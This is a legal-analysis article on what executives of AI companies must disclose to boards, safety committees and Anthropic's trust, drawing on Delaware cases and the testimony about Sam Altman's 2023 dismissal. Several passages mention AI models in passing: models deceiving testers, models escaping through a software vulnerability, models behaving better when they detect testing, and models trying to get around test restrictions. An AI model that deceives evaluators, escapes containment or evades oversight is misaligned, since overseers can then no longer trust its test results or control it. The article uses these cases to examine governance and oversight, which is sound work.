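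Anthropic's officers have a less direct relationship with the Long-Term Benefit Trust than with the board. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic's lawyers describe the trust as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. The trustees' duty is to pursue that goal, while Anthropic's officers serve the company, in which the trust is a stockholder with an unusual class of shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported. He now has a duty to keep Anthropic's board informed, but no matching duty to the trustees.

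The trustees have some rights to information. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and by loops's reading the amended version required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The notice is probably meant to give the trustees time to act through the directors they elect. The trust agreement may contain more such rights, but it was still private in early October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed later that month, describes the trustees' power to elect and remove directors but mentions no right to information. The share sale also involved new classes of stock, so the charter's wording may have changed again.

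This kind of notice covers transactions. If a Claude model deceived its testers, Anthropic would not have to tell the trustees under either of loops's examples unless it planned to transfer the model. Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks. The trustees presumably receive briefings for that purpose, but the people asking for advice usually choose the subject and which documents their advisers see.

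Stockholder law fills part of the gap. *Malone v. Brincat* fits the trust quite well because the trust is a stockholder, though the case is a poor guide to what an executive owes a board. Anthropic's directors may not knowingly give the trustees false information about the company, and since officers owe the same fiduciary duties, the ban probably covers executives too. If the board asked the trustees to approve something as stockholders, it would have to disclose everything material to that choice. But the trustees' main job is to decide whom to elect and remove, which they can do without any request from the board, and it is doubtful that the duty of full disclosure applies then. An executive who told the trustees little but never lied to them would probably have broken no rule.

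### A director's right to see the records

Directors can seek information themselves under section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. The court can attach conditions to the inspection.

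In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster described a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered". Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest stockholder, which was trying to replace the rest of the board. Other directors prepared a major financial deal without telling him, and the board approved it at short notice over his objection. He sued and asked for the company's documents, including its lawyers' advice. Laster ruled that a company generally cannot use legal privilege to deny a director access to advice its lawyers gave the board while he served on it.

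Laster recognised three limits:

- The director can agree beforehand to receive less, for example in a contract with the company.
- The board can set up a special committee without the director, and the committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself. The board must do this openly, with the director's knowledge.
- The company can withhold legal advice once it and the director are so clearly opposed that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the company's lawyers.

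An AI company's board could use a special committee to investigate whether a chief executive who is also a director had misled the board. The chief executive would know that the committee existed but would not see its papers. A director who sued the company over a model release would probably lose access to the company's legal advice about the lawsuit, but not to the model's test results.

None of these limits lets an executive decide alone that a director should not see something. The management of WeWork, the office company, refused to give privileged documents to a special committee of its board. The Court of Chancery held in 2020 that management had no power to withhold such documents from directors on its own authority.

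The right applies only at the company where the director serves. At OpenAI, the nine directors who sit on both boards can demand the PBC's test logs under section 220(d), but Kolter and Paul Christiano cannot, because they are directors of the Foundation alone. The two members of the SSC who are most independent of the PBC therefore have the weakest statutory right to see its records, and must rely on contracts, on observing its meetings or on their colleagues. The Foundation could ask for records as a stockholder, but since Delaware amended its statute in 2025, that right mostly covers formal documents, such as minutes and board materials, which are of little use to someone who suspects that executives withheld information from the board.

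*Kalisman* also bears on whether a director may share information. Laster wrote that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director it put on the board, if everyone understands that the director is there to represent it. He applied this principle in *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange* (2023), ruling that a company could not withhold legal advice from an investment fund whose representative had sat on its board. The company could have protected itself by making an agreement or openly forming a committee, but had done neither.

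The Foundation has a good claim under this rule because it appoints all of the PBC's directors. Anthropic's trust has a weaker claim. Both members of Anthropic's safety committee appear to hold seats that the trust fills, so in principle they could share everything they learn with the trustees. But they are neither trustees nor employees of the trust, and it is unclear whether Anthropic regards them as the trust's representatives or as independent directors whom the trust chose. Anthropic could settle this with a sentence in its governance guidelines.

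### Reasons an executive might give for silence

Executives of AI companies hold some information that would be dangerous if the wrong people got it. But section 8.11 excuses an agent from passing on a material fact only if doing so would violate a superior duty to somebody else. The risk that a fact will spread is usually a reason to limit who hears the details and how they hear them.

Classified work comes closest to fully excusing an executive for withholding information from the board. Disclosing classified information to someone not authorised to receive it can be a crime, so an executive can share it only with directors who have both a security clearance and a need to know. US rules for defence contractors require certain senior managers to hold clearances and let a board pass a resolution that formally excludes other directors from classified material. The excluded directors then know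 that such material exists and which colleagues can see it. This is close to the advance agreement in *Kalisman*.

Executives can cite secrecy rules only for information that is classified. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is public knowledge, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed it. Unless the answers were classified, an executive could tell the committee which models the contract covered and whether those models kept their usual safeguards, without describing any military operation. Boards can also look for members who could easily get security clearance. Chris Stubbs, whom Anthropic's trust added in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence.

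Legal privilege does not justify withholding anything from the PBC's own directors, except where *Kalisman* allows it. Sharing privileged material with the SSC is riskier. Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and the client can lose it by showing them to an outsider. Because the Foundation is a separate entity and only a partial owner, someone suing OpenAI could argue that the PBC gave up privilege by sharing its lawyers' advice with the SSC. Companies usually handle this with a common-interest agreement, under which separate clients share advice on a legal matter that concerns them both. That would not work if the SSC were investigating whether the PBC had broken its agreement with the Foundation, because the PBC and the Foundation would then be opponents and the committee would need its own lawyers.

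Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts. A company may be able to withhold its lawyer's memo about an escaped model, but it cannot make the escape itself secret by telling a lawyer about it. Companies often ask board observers to leave while lawyers give advice, because observers are not directors and their presence can endanger the privilege. The California memorandum gives Kolter "full observation rights" and makes no exception for legal advice, so an executive who sent him out of the room would need to find one in the unpublished contracts.

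Security researchers normally keep the details of a software vulnerability private until a fix is ready, because each additional person who knows how to exploit it adds some risk. But an overseer rarely needs those details. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. An executive could have told the SSC that the models had got out, how serious the flaw was and when the company expected a fix, without naming the product or explaining the method. The technical account could follow once the fix was out. If the committee had to decide before then whether testing should continue, one or two members with the right expertise could see the full account under strict controls.

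Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are worth stealing because anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Directors have almost no reason to hold a copy, but they do need to know whether the weights are well protected. An executive who cited security to hide poor security would be misusing that reason for withholding information. A detailed description of the defences is more sensitive, and directors could read it on a company computer instead of receiving it by email. The California memorandum takes a similar approach to OpenAI's research and intellectual property. Arrangements for the Foundation's access must preserve the intellectual property's value, so the company may control how its overseers see the material, but this does not entitle it to refuse them access.

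A general fear of leaks is the weakest reason for withholding information from directors. Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, and the company can sue one who breaks it. Delaware courts have refused to let directors inspect records when there was real evidence of a threat. In *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services* (2016), the Court of Chancery turned down a director after the company showed that he was likely to use its records to help a competitor. An executive with such evidence can take it to the board's chair, and the board can respond openly with an agreement or a committee. Finding a director too talkative or too likely to object is not such evidence, and courts could see withholding information for that reason as fraud on the board.

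Anthropic's trustees are outside the board, so the company would want them to sign confidentiality agreements before it showed them sensitive test results. Its lawyers may also worry about federal securities rules, which have applied to it as a public company since November and restrict private disclosures to selected stockholders. Those rules make an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. With such an agreement, Anthropic could brief the trustees as fully as it briefs its directors, though the publicly described notice rights don't require it to.

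## What information is material to a board whose mandate is safety?

Executives must tell a board only the facts that are material and any others the directors have said they want. Under Delaware law, what is material to directors depends on what they have to decide. This test is separate from the one in securities law, which lawyers know better and where "material" means important to investors. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, an executive could honestly conclude that most safety problems are too small to interest investors.

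### The test for investors

The U.S. Supreme Court established the investor test in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted TSC's other stockholders to exchange their shares for National's securities. The document asking for their votes did not mention that National's chief executive chaired TSC's board. A federal appeals court held that the omission was material because it considered a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

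The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact did not have to be one that would have changed the vote, but it had to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. TSC's omission did not clearly meet that standard, because stockholders could read in the same document that National owned 34% of the company and had nominated half its directors.

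The importance of an event is harder to judge when the event may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, while its executives were meeting with Combustion Engineering. Basic's board accepted Combustion's offer in December 1978, and stockholders who had sold before the announcement sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on price and structure.

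Justice Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected any fixed test for when an uncertain event is material. Materiality depends on how probable the event is and how large it would be, "in light of the totality of the company activity". An unlikely merger can therefore be material to a small company, because it would change almost everything about the business.

Blackmun also addressed two reasons AI executives might give for staying silent. Some judges had worried that investors would take tentative talks too seriously, and he quoted another judge's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Others wanted to keep negotiations secret. Blackmun answered that secrecy may affect whether a company has a duty to disclose a fact, but not whether the fact is important. By the same reasoning, an executive who has good reason to restrict the details of a dangerous capability should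 not conclude that the capability is immaterial.

Federal courts still rely on both cases. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has model instructions that tell jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time, not in hindsight.

### The test for directors

Delaware adopted the federal materiality test for disclosures to stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court set out a different test for directors in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early ruling in the Disney litigation. Stockholders complained that Disney's board had approved Michael Ovitz's employment contract without knowing how much Disney would owe him if it dismissed him through no fault of his own. Graef Crystal, the board's pay expert, later admitted that nobody had added up the severance package and said he wished they had.

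Information is material to a board if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" when they exercise their duty of care in making decisions. This definition comes from a twenty-year-old footnote that Justice Valihura (2020) quoted in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*. The footnote distinguishes this meaning from the one that applies to stockholders in a "quite different context".

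Under *Brehm*, directors must consider material facts only if these are reasonably available. The court thought the cost of dismissing Ovitz was material, because the sum was large, and reasonably available, because someone could have calculated it from information at hand. So a figure that nobody has calculated can be a material fact. (The complaint still failed as drafted, because the law presumed that the directors had relied on Crystal in good faith.) *Brehm* was about the directors' own duty to inform themselves, but it is also relevant to officers at an AI company. If their staff could estimate a risk from information they already have and never do so, the missing estimate may be something the board should have had.

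The court did not explain at length why it kept the two tests separate, but directors and stockholders get information very differently. Stockholders rely on public documents that competitors can also read, and have little chance to ask questions. Directors deliberate in private and can request more information. As Valihura pointed out, directors cannot meet their duty to inform themselves if fellow directors or advisers withhold material facts from them.

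### The pay proposal in *Haley*

In 2015 Towers Watson, a consulting firm, agreed to merge with Willis, an insurance broker. Towers was the stronger company, but its stockholders would get only 49.9% of the combined business, plus a dividend of $4.87 a share. The package was worth 9% less than their shares had been trading for. John Haley, the chief executive and chairman of Towers, had negotiated the deal. The board knew that he would run the combined company and would earn more there because it would be about twice the size of Towers.

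In September, with many Towers stockholders already unhappy, the investment firm ValueAct, Willis's second-largest stockholder, gave Haley a three-page document about his future pay. Over his last three years at Towers, Haley could have earned at most about $24 million in long-term stock awards. Under ValueAct's proposal, he could earn more than $140 million in his first three years at the new company. ValueAct's co-founder, Jeffrey Ubben, sat on the Willis board and was likely to join the board that would set Haley's pay.

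According to the complaint, Haley never told the Towers board about the proposal. In November the merger was close to failing, with only about 43% of the votes received so far in favour. Haley and Ubben agreed to raise the dividend to $10. The plaintiffs alleged that Haley had settled for the least that would get the merger approved, when his job was to get as much as he could. ISS, a firm that advises stockholders on how to vote, thought the dividend should be at least $13.44. In December, 62% of Towers stockholders approved the merger.

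The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because it thought no reasonable director would have found the proposal significant. It gave three reasons:

- The board already knew that Haley would be running a larger company for more money.
- Haley had kept the board generally informed about the negotiations.
- ValueAct's document was only a proposal, and the largest payouts depended on "pie-in-the-sky outcomes".

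The Delaware Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one. Justice Valihura accepted that the board knew Haley would get a raise, but it did not know that someone on the other side had shown him a pay plan worth more than five times his old one just before he went back to renegotiate the price. The proposal had deepened a conflict that the board knew about only in general terms. She added that a board may let a conflicted executive negotiate for the company only if the executive adequately discloses the conflict and the board manages it.

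Haley's general updates did not help him, because they left out the proposal. The Court of Chancery had noted that he was not completely silent, since he had discussed the proposal with Towers's head of benefits. Valihura replied that the head of benefits was an officer, not a director.

She also agreed that the proposal bound nobody, but said "that is not the point", because the question was whether it could have influenced Haley while he was negotiating. He had allegedly asked for "even more leverage" than ValueAct offered, and the contract he eventually received had a higher maximum payout than the proposal, so the people involved can't have thought the targets wholly unrealistic. Gilbert Ray, who chaired the Towers board's compensation committee, had testified that he would have wanted to know about the pay discussions. The Court of Chancery had discounted this testimony, but Valihura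 considered it significant because Ray was apparently a disinterested director speaking under oath.

The proposal was material because of what directors could have learned from it about the man negotiating for them, not because of its size. The whole merger was worth $18 billion, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so $140 million was less than 1% of the deal, and directors could reasonably have ignored a cost that small.

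Justice Vaughn dissented. He accepted the majority's account of the law but thought the proposal added nothing important to what the board knew. The directors had let Haley negotiate even though he stood to gain a great deal from a merger. The complaint did not show that Haley had discussed his pay with Ubben after the presentation, beyond thanking him for it. Vaughn also gave little weight to Ray's testimony, since Ray had not explained what he meant by "discussing" pay or said that the proposal would have mattered to his decision. This criticism of Ray's testimony was reasonable, because people want to know many things that would not affect their decisions.

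*Haley* is good authority for the definition of materiality and for the view that such an omission can be material, but it doesn't establish that Haley did anything wrong. The court ruled before any trial, so it decided only whether the plaintiffs could conceivably win on the facts they alleged. Valihura stressed that the court was not finding that Haley had put his own interests first.

She also thought that the proposal would have been material to stockholders, as a federal appeals court had already held in 2019. Halper, Stanisci and Bieger observed in *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations*, an analysis from the law firm Cadwalader, that the court had passed up a chance to merge the two tests while accepting that they often lead to the same result. That overlap is unsurprising in a dispute about the price of a company, because the directors were bargaining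 on behalf of the stockholders and both groups cared about the price. A board with a safety mandate cares about safety, so the two tests can give it very different answers.

### The limit in *Oracle*

The Delaware Supreme Court applied the board test again in January 2025, this time after a full trial. Oracle had bought NetSuite, a software company in which Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison also held a large stake. Ellison stayed out of the negotiations, which a special committee of Oracle's board handled. Stockholders argued that he should have told the committee how he planned to run NetSuite after the purchase. They said Oracle would then have paid closer to $74.58 a share than the $109 it did pay.

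The court held that a fiduciary who withholds material information from a board fails to act in good faith and is therefore disloyal. This supports the view that silence alone can breach the duty of loyalty, although the court was discussing fiduciaries with a conflict of interest. But the stockholders lost because Ellison's plans were not material. The committee already knew that NetSuite was addressing his earlier criticisms, and his plans would not have changed the deal's basic value. An executive can have unusual insight into a decision without knowing anything material that the board doesn't already know.

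### From share prices to injuries

*Brehm* defines information as material if it is important to directors in the decisions they have to make, and the definition does not mention money. A board's governing documents determine what those decisions are and what the directors may consider. The SSC has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's charter requires the directors of the public benefit corporation to disregard stockholders' returns on such questions. A fact can therefore be very important to these bodies even if it would never affect a share price.

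Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $2 billion. The expected loss is $2 million, or 0.0004% of the company's value, and few investors would care about it. Even if the accident were certain, it would cost them only 0.4%.

Now suppose the accident would injure 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten injuries. A director whose job is to protect the public would want to know that before voting on the release, as well as what the company could do to reduce it.

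As the company grows, a given accident becomes less material under the investor test, but the harm to the 10,000 people is no smaller. If the company had been worth only $50 billion, the same risk would have been ten times as large a share of its value.

The risk could also change the decision. Suppose a one-week delay would remove the danger but cost $50 million in sales. A board concerned only with returns would not spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. Directors who are not allowed to consider sales would compare ten expected injuries with the good the model could do for the public that week. They might still release it without delay, for example if doctors were waiting to use it, but they could not make that comparison without knowing about the risk.

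The calculation probably exaggerates the gap in some cases. A serious accident could cost the company far more than $2 billion through lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and investors would care about that. A disaster large enough to destroy the company would be material under either test. The gap is widest when the harm falls mostly on outsiders and the company would pay for little of it.

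For Anthropic's directors, who must balance the public benefit against stockholders' returns, both the ten injuries and the lost sales are material.

### Near misses

Near misses are material to a safety board because they are evidence of how likely an accident is. Investors rarely have a reason to hear about them, since they cost the company almost nothing.

The same invented company shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose its engineers think the odds are ten to one that the model's safeguards are sound. The chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000 if the safeguards are sound and 1 in 100 if they have a hidden flaw. Weighted by those odds, the chance is the 1 in 1,000 used above. Then the company has a near miss of a kind that is ten times as likely with flawed safeguards as with sound ones. The odds that the safeguards are sound fall to even, and the chance of the accident rises to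 about 1 in 200. The expected toll rises from ten injuries to about fifty, although nobody has been hurt. The expected financial loss rises to about $10 million, which is still only 0.002% of the company's value.

Executives who kept quiet about such an event would probably give much the same reasons as the Court of Chancery gave in *Haley*. They might say that the directors already knew that models sometimes misbehave. The Towers directors also knew that Haley would get a raise, but they did not know about the event that made the problem much worse. Regular briefings about testing would not make up for leaving out such an event. Telling the company's internal safety group would not be enough either, because its members are employees, as Haley's head of benefits was.

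Executives have a better excuse than these when engineers have not yet confirmed what happened, because early findings are often wrong and a board that heard every false alarm would soon stop listening. But under *Haley*, uncertainty does not by itself make information immaterial. An executive can report a finding as unconfirmed, and directors with some technical knowledge can understand the difference.

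### Doubts about safeguards

When a board approves a release, it usually relies on a safeguard to keep the risk down, so anything that casts real doubt on the safeguard also casts doubt on the approval. If the 1-in-1,000 estimate assumes that a filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, but the filter blocks only 90, ten times as many get through. The chance of an accident could then be about 1 in 100, with an expected toll of 100 injuries.

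Doubts about how the filter was tested can be as material as the test result. The engineers might have measured the 99% on easy examples, or the model might have behaved better because it could tell that it was being tested. The figure would then be accurate but still badly mislead the directors, who would take it as a prediction of what will happen after release.

Directors also need to know how confident the company is in its risk estimates. Nobody has long experience of accidents caused by frontier models, so engineers who estimate a risk at 1 in 1,000 may think the true figure is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. A committee that could ask for another month of testing would want to know how much the testing might narrow that range. If an executive reports only the 1 in 1,000 estimate, the committee won't have the main reason to wait for more testing.

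### Internal dissent

Companies tend to settle internal disagreements before a paper reaches the board, so directors may read that the safety team has reviewed a model without learning that the team's head of testing objected. Such a disagreement has no dollar value, and investors would seldom hear of it, but it can be the best sign available to directors that the official estimate is less reliable than it looks.

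The nearest Delaware case is about disclosure to stockholders. In *Appel v. Berkman* (2018), the chairman of Diamond Resorts abstained when its board voted on selling the company. Stockholders learned that he had abstained but not why. As Halper and colleagues recount, the Delaware Supreme Court said that proxy statements "are not intended to be mysteries solved by their audience". The court rejected the defendants' argument that a director's reasons for dissenting or abstaining can never be material.

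The reasoning applies at least as well to a board, which can question the person who disagrees. It also fits the rule against half-truths. Faegre Drinker explains in its guide to stockholder disclosure that if a board chooses to describe part of a sale process, it must describe that part completely and fairly. An executive who tells a safety committee that the company's experts support a release should also mention the experts who don't.

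Not every complaint is material. An unanswered objection that a safeguard does not work, made by the engineer who built it, is almost certainly material. One researcher's general feeling that the company moves too fast probably is not, though a committee might well want to know if a third of the safety staff shared it.

### Would directors drown in information?

A frontier AI company runs a huge number of tests, and nearly all have some connection to a possible disaster. If small chances of great harm are material, every test result may seem material. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight deaths. An executive who applied this standard literally would send the board every log the company has, and the part-time directors would find nothing useful in the logs.

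In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly feared that if the threshold were too low, managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". That was one of its reasons for rejecting the word "might".

High stakes alone, however, do not make a fact material. The fact must also change what the directors have reason to believe. The near miss in the example mattered because it was ten times as likely with flawed safeguards as with sound ones. A test result that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds at ten to one, however terrible the accident would be. Many results barely change the odds because they are roughly what directors would have expected from the last report to the board. Executives need not report the one-in-a-billion catastrophe again either, unless someone has learned something that makes it more likely.

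The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Brehm* that a board need not know every fact. In *Oracle*, Ellison won because his plans would have added little to what the committee already knew.

A safety mandate also makes some information less important. Directors who are barred from considering revenue when they vote on a release do not need the sales forecast for that vote, which leaves more room for test results. Material information can also be brief. If models tried to get around their test restrictions forty times this quarter and six times last quarter, this quarter's logs might fill thousands of pages, but a committee may need only those two numbers and an explanation of the worst attempt.

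Executives can hide a fact from the board by sending too much information. Faegre Drinker advises directors to leave out detail that would obscure the key facts for stockholders. An executive who put the one alarming result on page 600 of an appendix could hardly claim to have made a reasonable effort to inform the board.

The objection still has some force, because executives have to apply the test before any court has ruled. In *Haley*, a trial judge and one justice thought that a three-page document about pay was immaterial, and four justices thought it could be material. Judges have decades of experience with executive pay, while an executive looking at a strange test result has much less to go on and will sometimes report too much or too little. Reporting too much is usually the smaller mistake, since a director can skip a page but cannot ask about an event that nobody has mentioned.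 Pillsbury concluded from *Haley* that directors should question negotiators about conflicts instead of relying on them to volunteer the information, and the same advice makes sense for safety.

### No ruling yet on a safety mandate

No court appears to have applied the board test to a safety mandate. *Brehm*, *Haley* and *Oracle* were about pay or the price of a deal, at companies run for their stockholders. Even for those companies, courts have given less guidance on what directors must disclose to each other than on what they must disclose to stockholders, because disputes between directors over disclosure do not often arise (Delaware Business Court Insider, 2020). Delaware judges have called safety "mission critical" in oversight cases such as *Marchand*, but the companies in those cases had ordinary mandates.

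A judge would probably begin with the committee's job. In *Oracle*, the court asked what a reasonable member of the board or of a special committee would have found significant, a test that could also apply to a committee with an unusual purpose. In a case about the SSC, the judge could order OpenAI to produce the unpublished resolution and contract that define the committee's authority.

The directors' testimony would matter too, as Ray's did. Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC repeatedly asked for more data is good evidence that its members consider test data important to their decisions. An executive who had withheld test data would struggle to argue that a reasonable member would not have cared.

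The executive would have a better defence if no release was pending. *Brehm* defines materiality by reference to directors' "decisionmaking", and all three cases concerned a contract or deal that the board had to approve. The executive could argue that a near miss during training, months before anyone proposed to release the model, was not relevant to any such decision. But the SSC's powers cover development as well as releases, so it can decide at almost any time to ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. A near miss in training is therefore relevant to a decision the committee could make that week, though a court might read *Brehm* more narrowly.

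## What was OpenAI's board told before it fired Sam Altman in 2023?

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as the board's chairman. In an announcement that day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work.

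The directors were in effect accusing Altman of breaching his duty of candor, but no court has ruled on the accusation. The public evidence came mostly from interviews and journalists' reconstructions until May 2026, when several of the people involved testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a case about OpenAI's charitable mission. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

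### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. Before the vote, he sent a 52-page memo to the other three, the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Sutskever discussed the memo in an October 2025 deposition. He later confirmed at trial that he had written it at the board's request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

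Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever conceded in the deposition, under questioning by a lawyer for OpenAI, that he had checked very little of what he wrote. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo alleged, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had suggested people the directors might want to interview but did not know whether the directors had interviewed them.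 He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

The outside directors, who no longer trusted the chief executive, relied heavily on screenshots that one executive had collected from another. They had few other ways to find out what was happening inside the company.

Both executives had possible motives. Murati became interim chief executive when Altman left. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board majority that was not "obviously friendly with Sam". By the time of the trial, each ran a competing AI company. But Sutskever testified in his deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him some reason not to harm it. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026)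 thought that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story.

### The specific allegations

According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified by video that the directors learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, not from the company's leaders. She must have meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also sat on the board and would have known about their own company's launch.

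That same winter, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account, which comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who drew on insiders. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of the same episode, adds that Toner found out by asking for the documentation.

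Around the same time, according to TBPN Digest, Microsoft began testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's formal approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. The lapse was primarily Microsoft's, and it raises a question about Altman's candor only if he knew about it and did not tell the directors.

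In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said on a podcast the next year that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Fortune, 2024). Press accounts describe the alleged lie as a claim that another director already wanted her to go. Sutskever, who was also a director, testified that he had in fact expressed support for her removal at some point. He said he had discussed it with Altman and had thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member.

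Murati's allegation concerns a model that OpenAI was preparing to release, apparently GPT-4 Turbo. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), she testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, which was an internal review group, not a board of directors. Murati said that Altman's statement was false. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department at the time, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She called the difference between his account and Altman's a "misalignment".

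Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati described the same habit more generally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her testimony that she was worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". The former directors also complained that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

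Altman answered most of this in general terms. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), he did not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", as DW reported. OpenAI relies mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety.

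| Alleged statement or omission | To whom | Who attests it | Under oath? | Answer from Altman or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance word of ChatGPT's launch | Outside directors | Toner | Yes | Altman blames miscommunication in general |
| A safety committee had approved three GPT-4 features, when it had approved one | The board | Hagey, from insiders' accounts | No | OpenAI points to WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal |
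| No report that a GPT-4 test in India lacked safety approval | The board | Press accounts | Unclear | The same finding |
| Another director wanted Toner off the board | Other directors | Toner, on a podcast | No | Altman denies misleading people; OpenAI did not respond to Fortune in 2024 |
| Lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati, an officer | Murati | Yes | Altman disagrees with her; OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he knew if the model had gone through review |
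| Conflicting plans for running the company | Sutskever and Pachocki | Sutskever | Yes | OpenAI's lawyer questioned whether this was lying |

### False statements to the board

If true, the claim about the three GPT-4 features would be the most serious in court, because it concerns a statement made to the board itself about a safeguard. Directors who believed that the committee had approved all three features would have had less reason to ask questions before GPT-4's release in March 2023.

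But a court would also want to know what Altman believed when he spoke to the board. If he knew that the committee had approved only one feature and told the board it had approved three, he was disloyal, whether or not he gained anything by it. He was careless at most if he had misread an email or assumed that two pending approvals would come through. The public account is also second-hand and unsworn. The minutes of the meeting and the committee's approval records would probably show what he said and whether it was wrong, but not why he said it.

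Altman also allegedly lied to directors about Toner's seat. The allegation matters, even though it did not concern a safety approval, because only the directors could dismiss Altman and he had a personal interest in who they were. A director deciding whether to ask a colleague to resign would want to know what the other directors really thought. The nearest case is *Macmillan*, where managers gave their board a false and alarming account of an investor who threatened their control.

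The evidence for this allegation is weaker than its legal basis. Toner was the target, and she was not under oath on the podcast. Given Sutskever's testimony, Altman could also have truthfully told someone that a director wanted her gone. Whether the allegation holds depends largely on which director he named and exactly what he said.

### A false statement to a fellow officer

Murati's allegation is better supported. Altman made the statement to her directly, she swore that it was false, and she had checked with the head of the legal department. But in 2023 she was an officer, not a director. Like the head of benefits in *Haley*, she did not stand in for the board, so misleading her did not in itself mislead the directors.

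A chief executive who invented legal advice to get a model past a safety check could still have breached his duty, because he would have been acting against the charity's purpose. He would also have had something to hide from the directors, and hiding it could be fraud on the board.

Like the pay proposal in *Haley*, the incident was material because knowing of it would have helped the directors judge the man they relied on. If Altman had misreported legal advice about a safety review, the directors would have had reason to doubt other assurances that a model had passed review, even when the model was safe.

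David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance, took a similar view at the trial. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also thought it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was giving an opinion on assumed facts that remain uncertain. The memo had a section on the episode, but when OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever, he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

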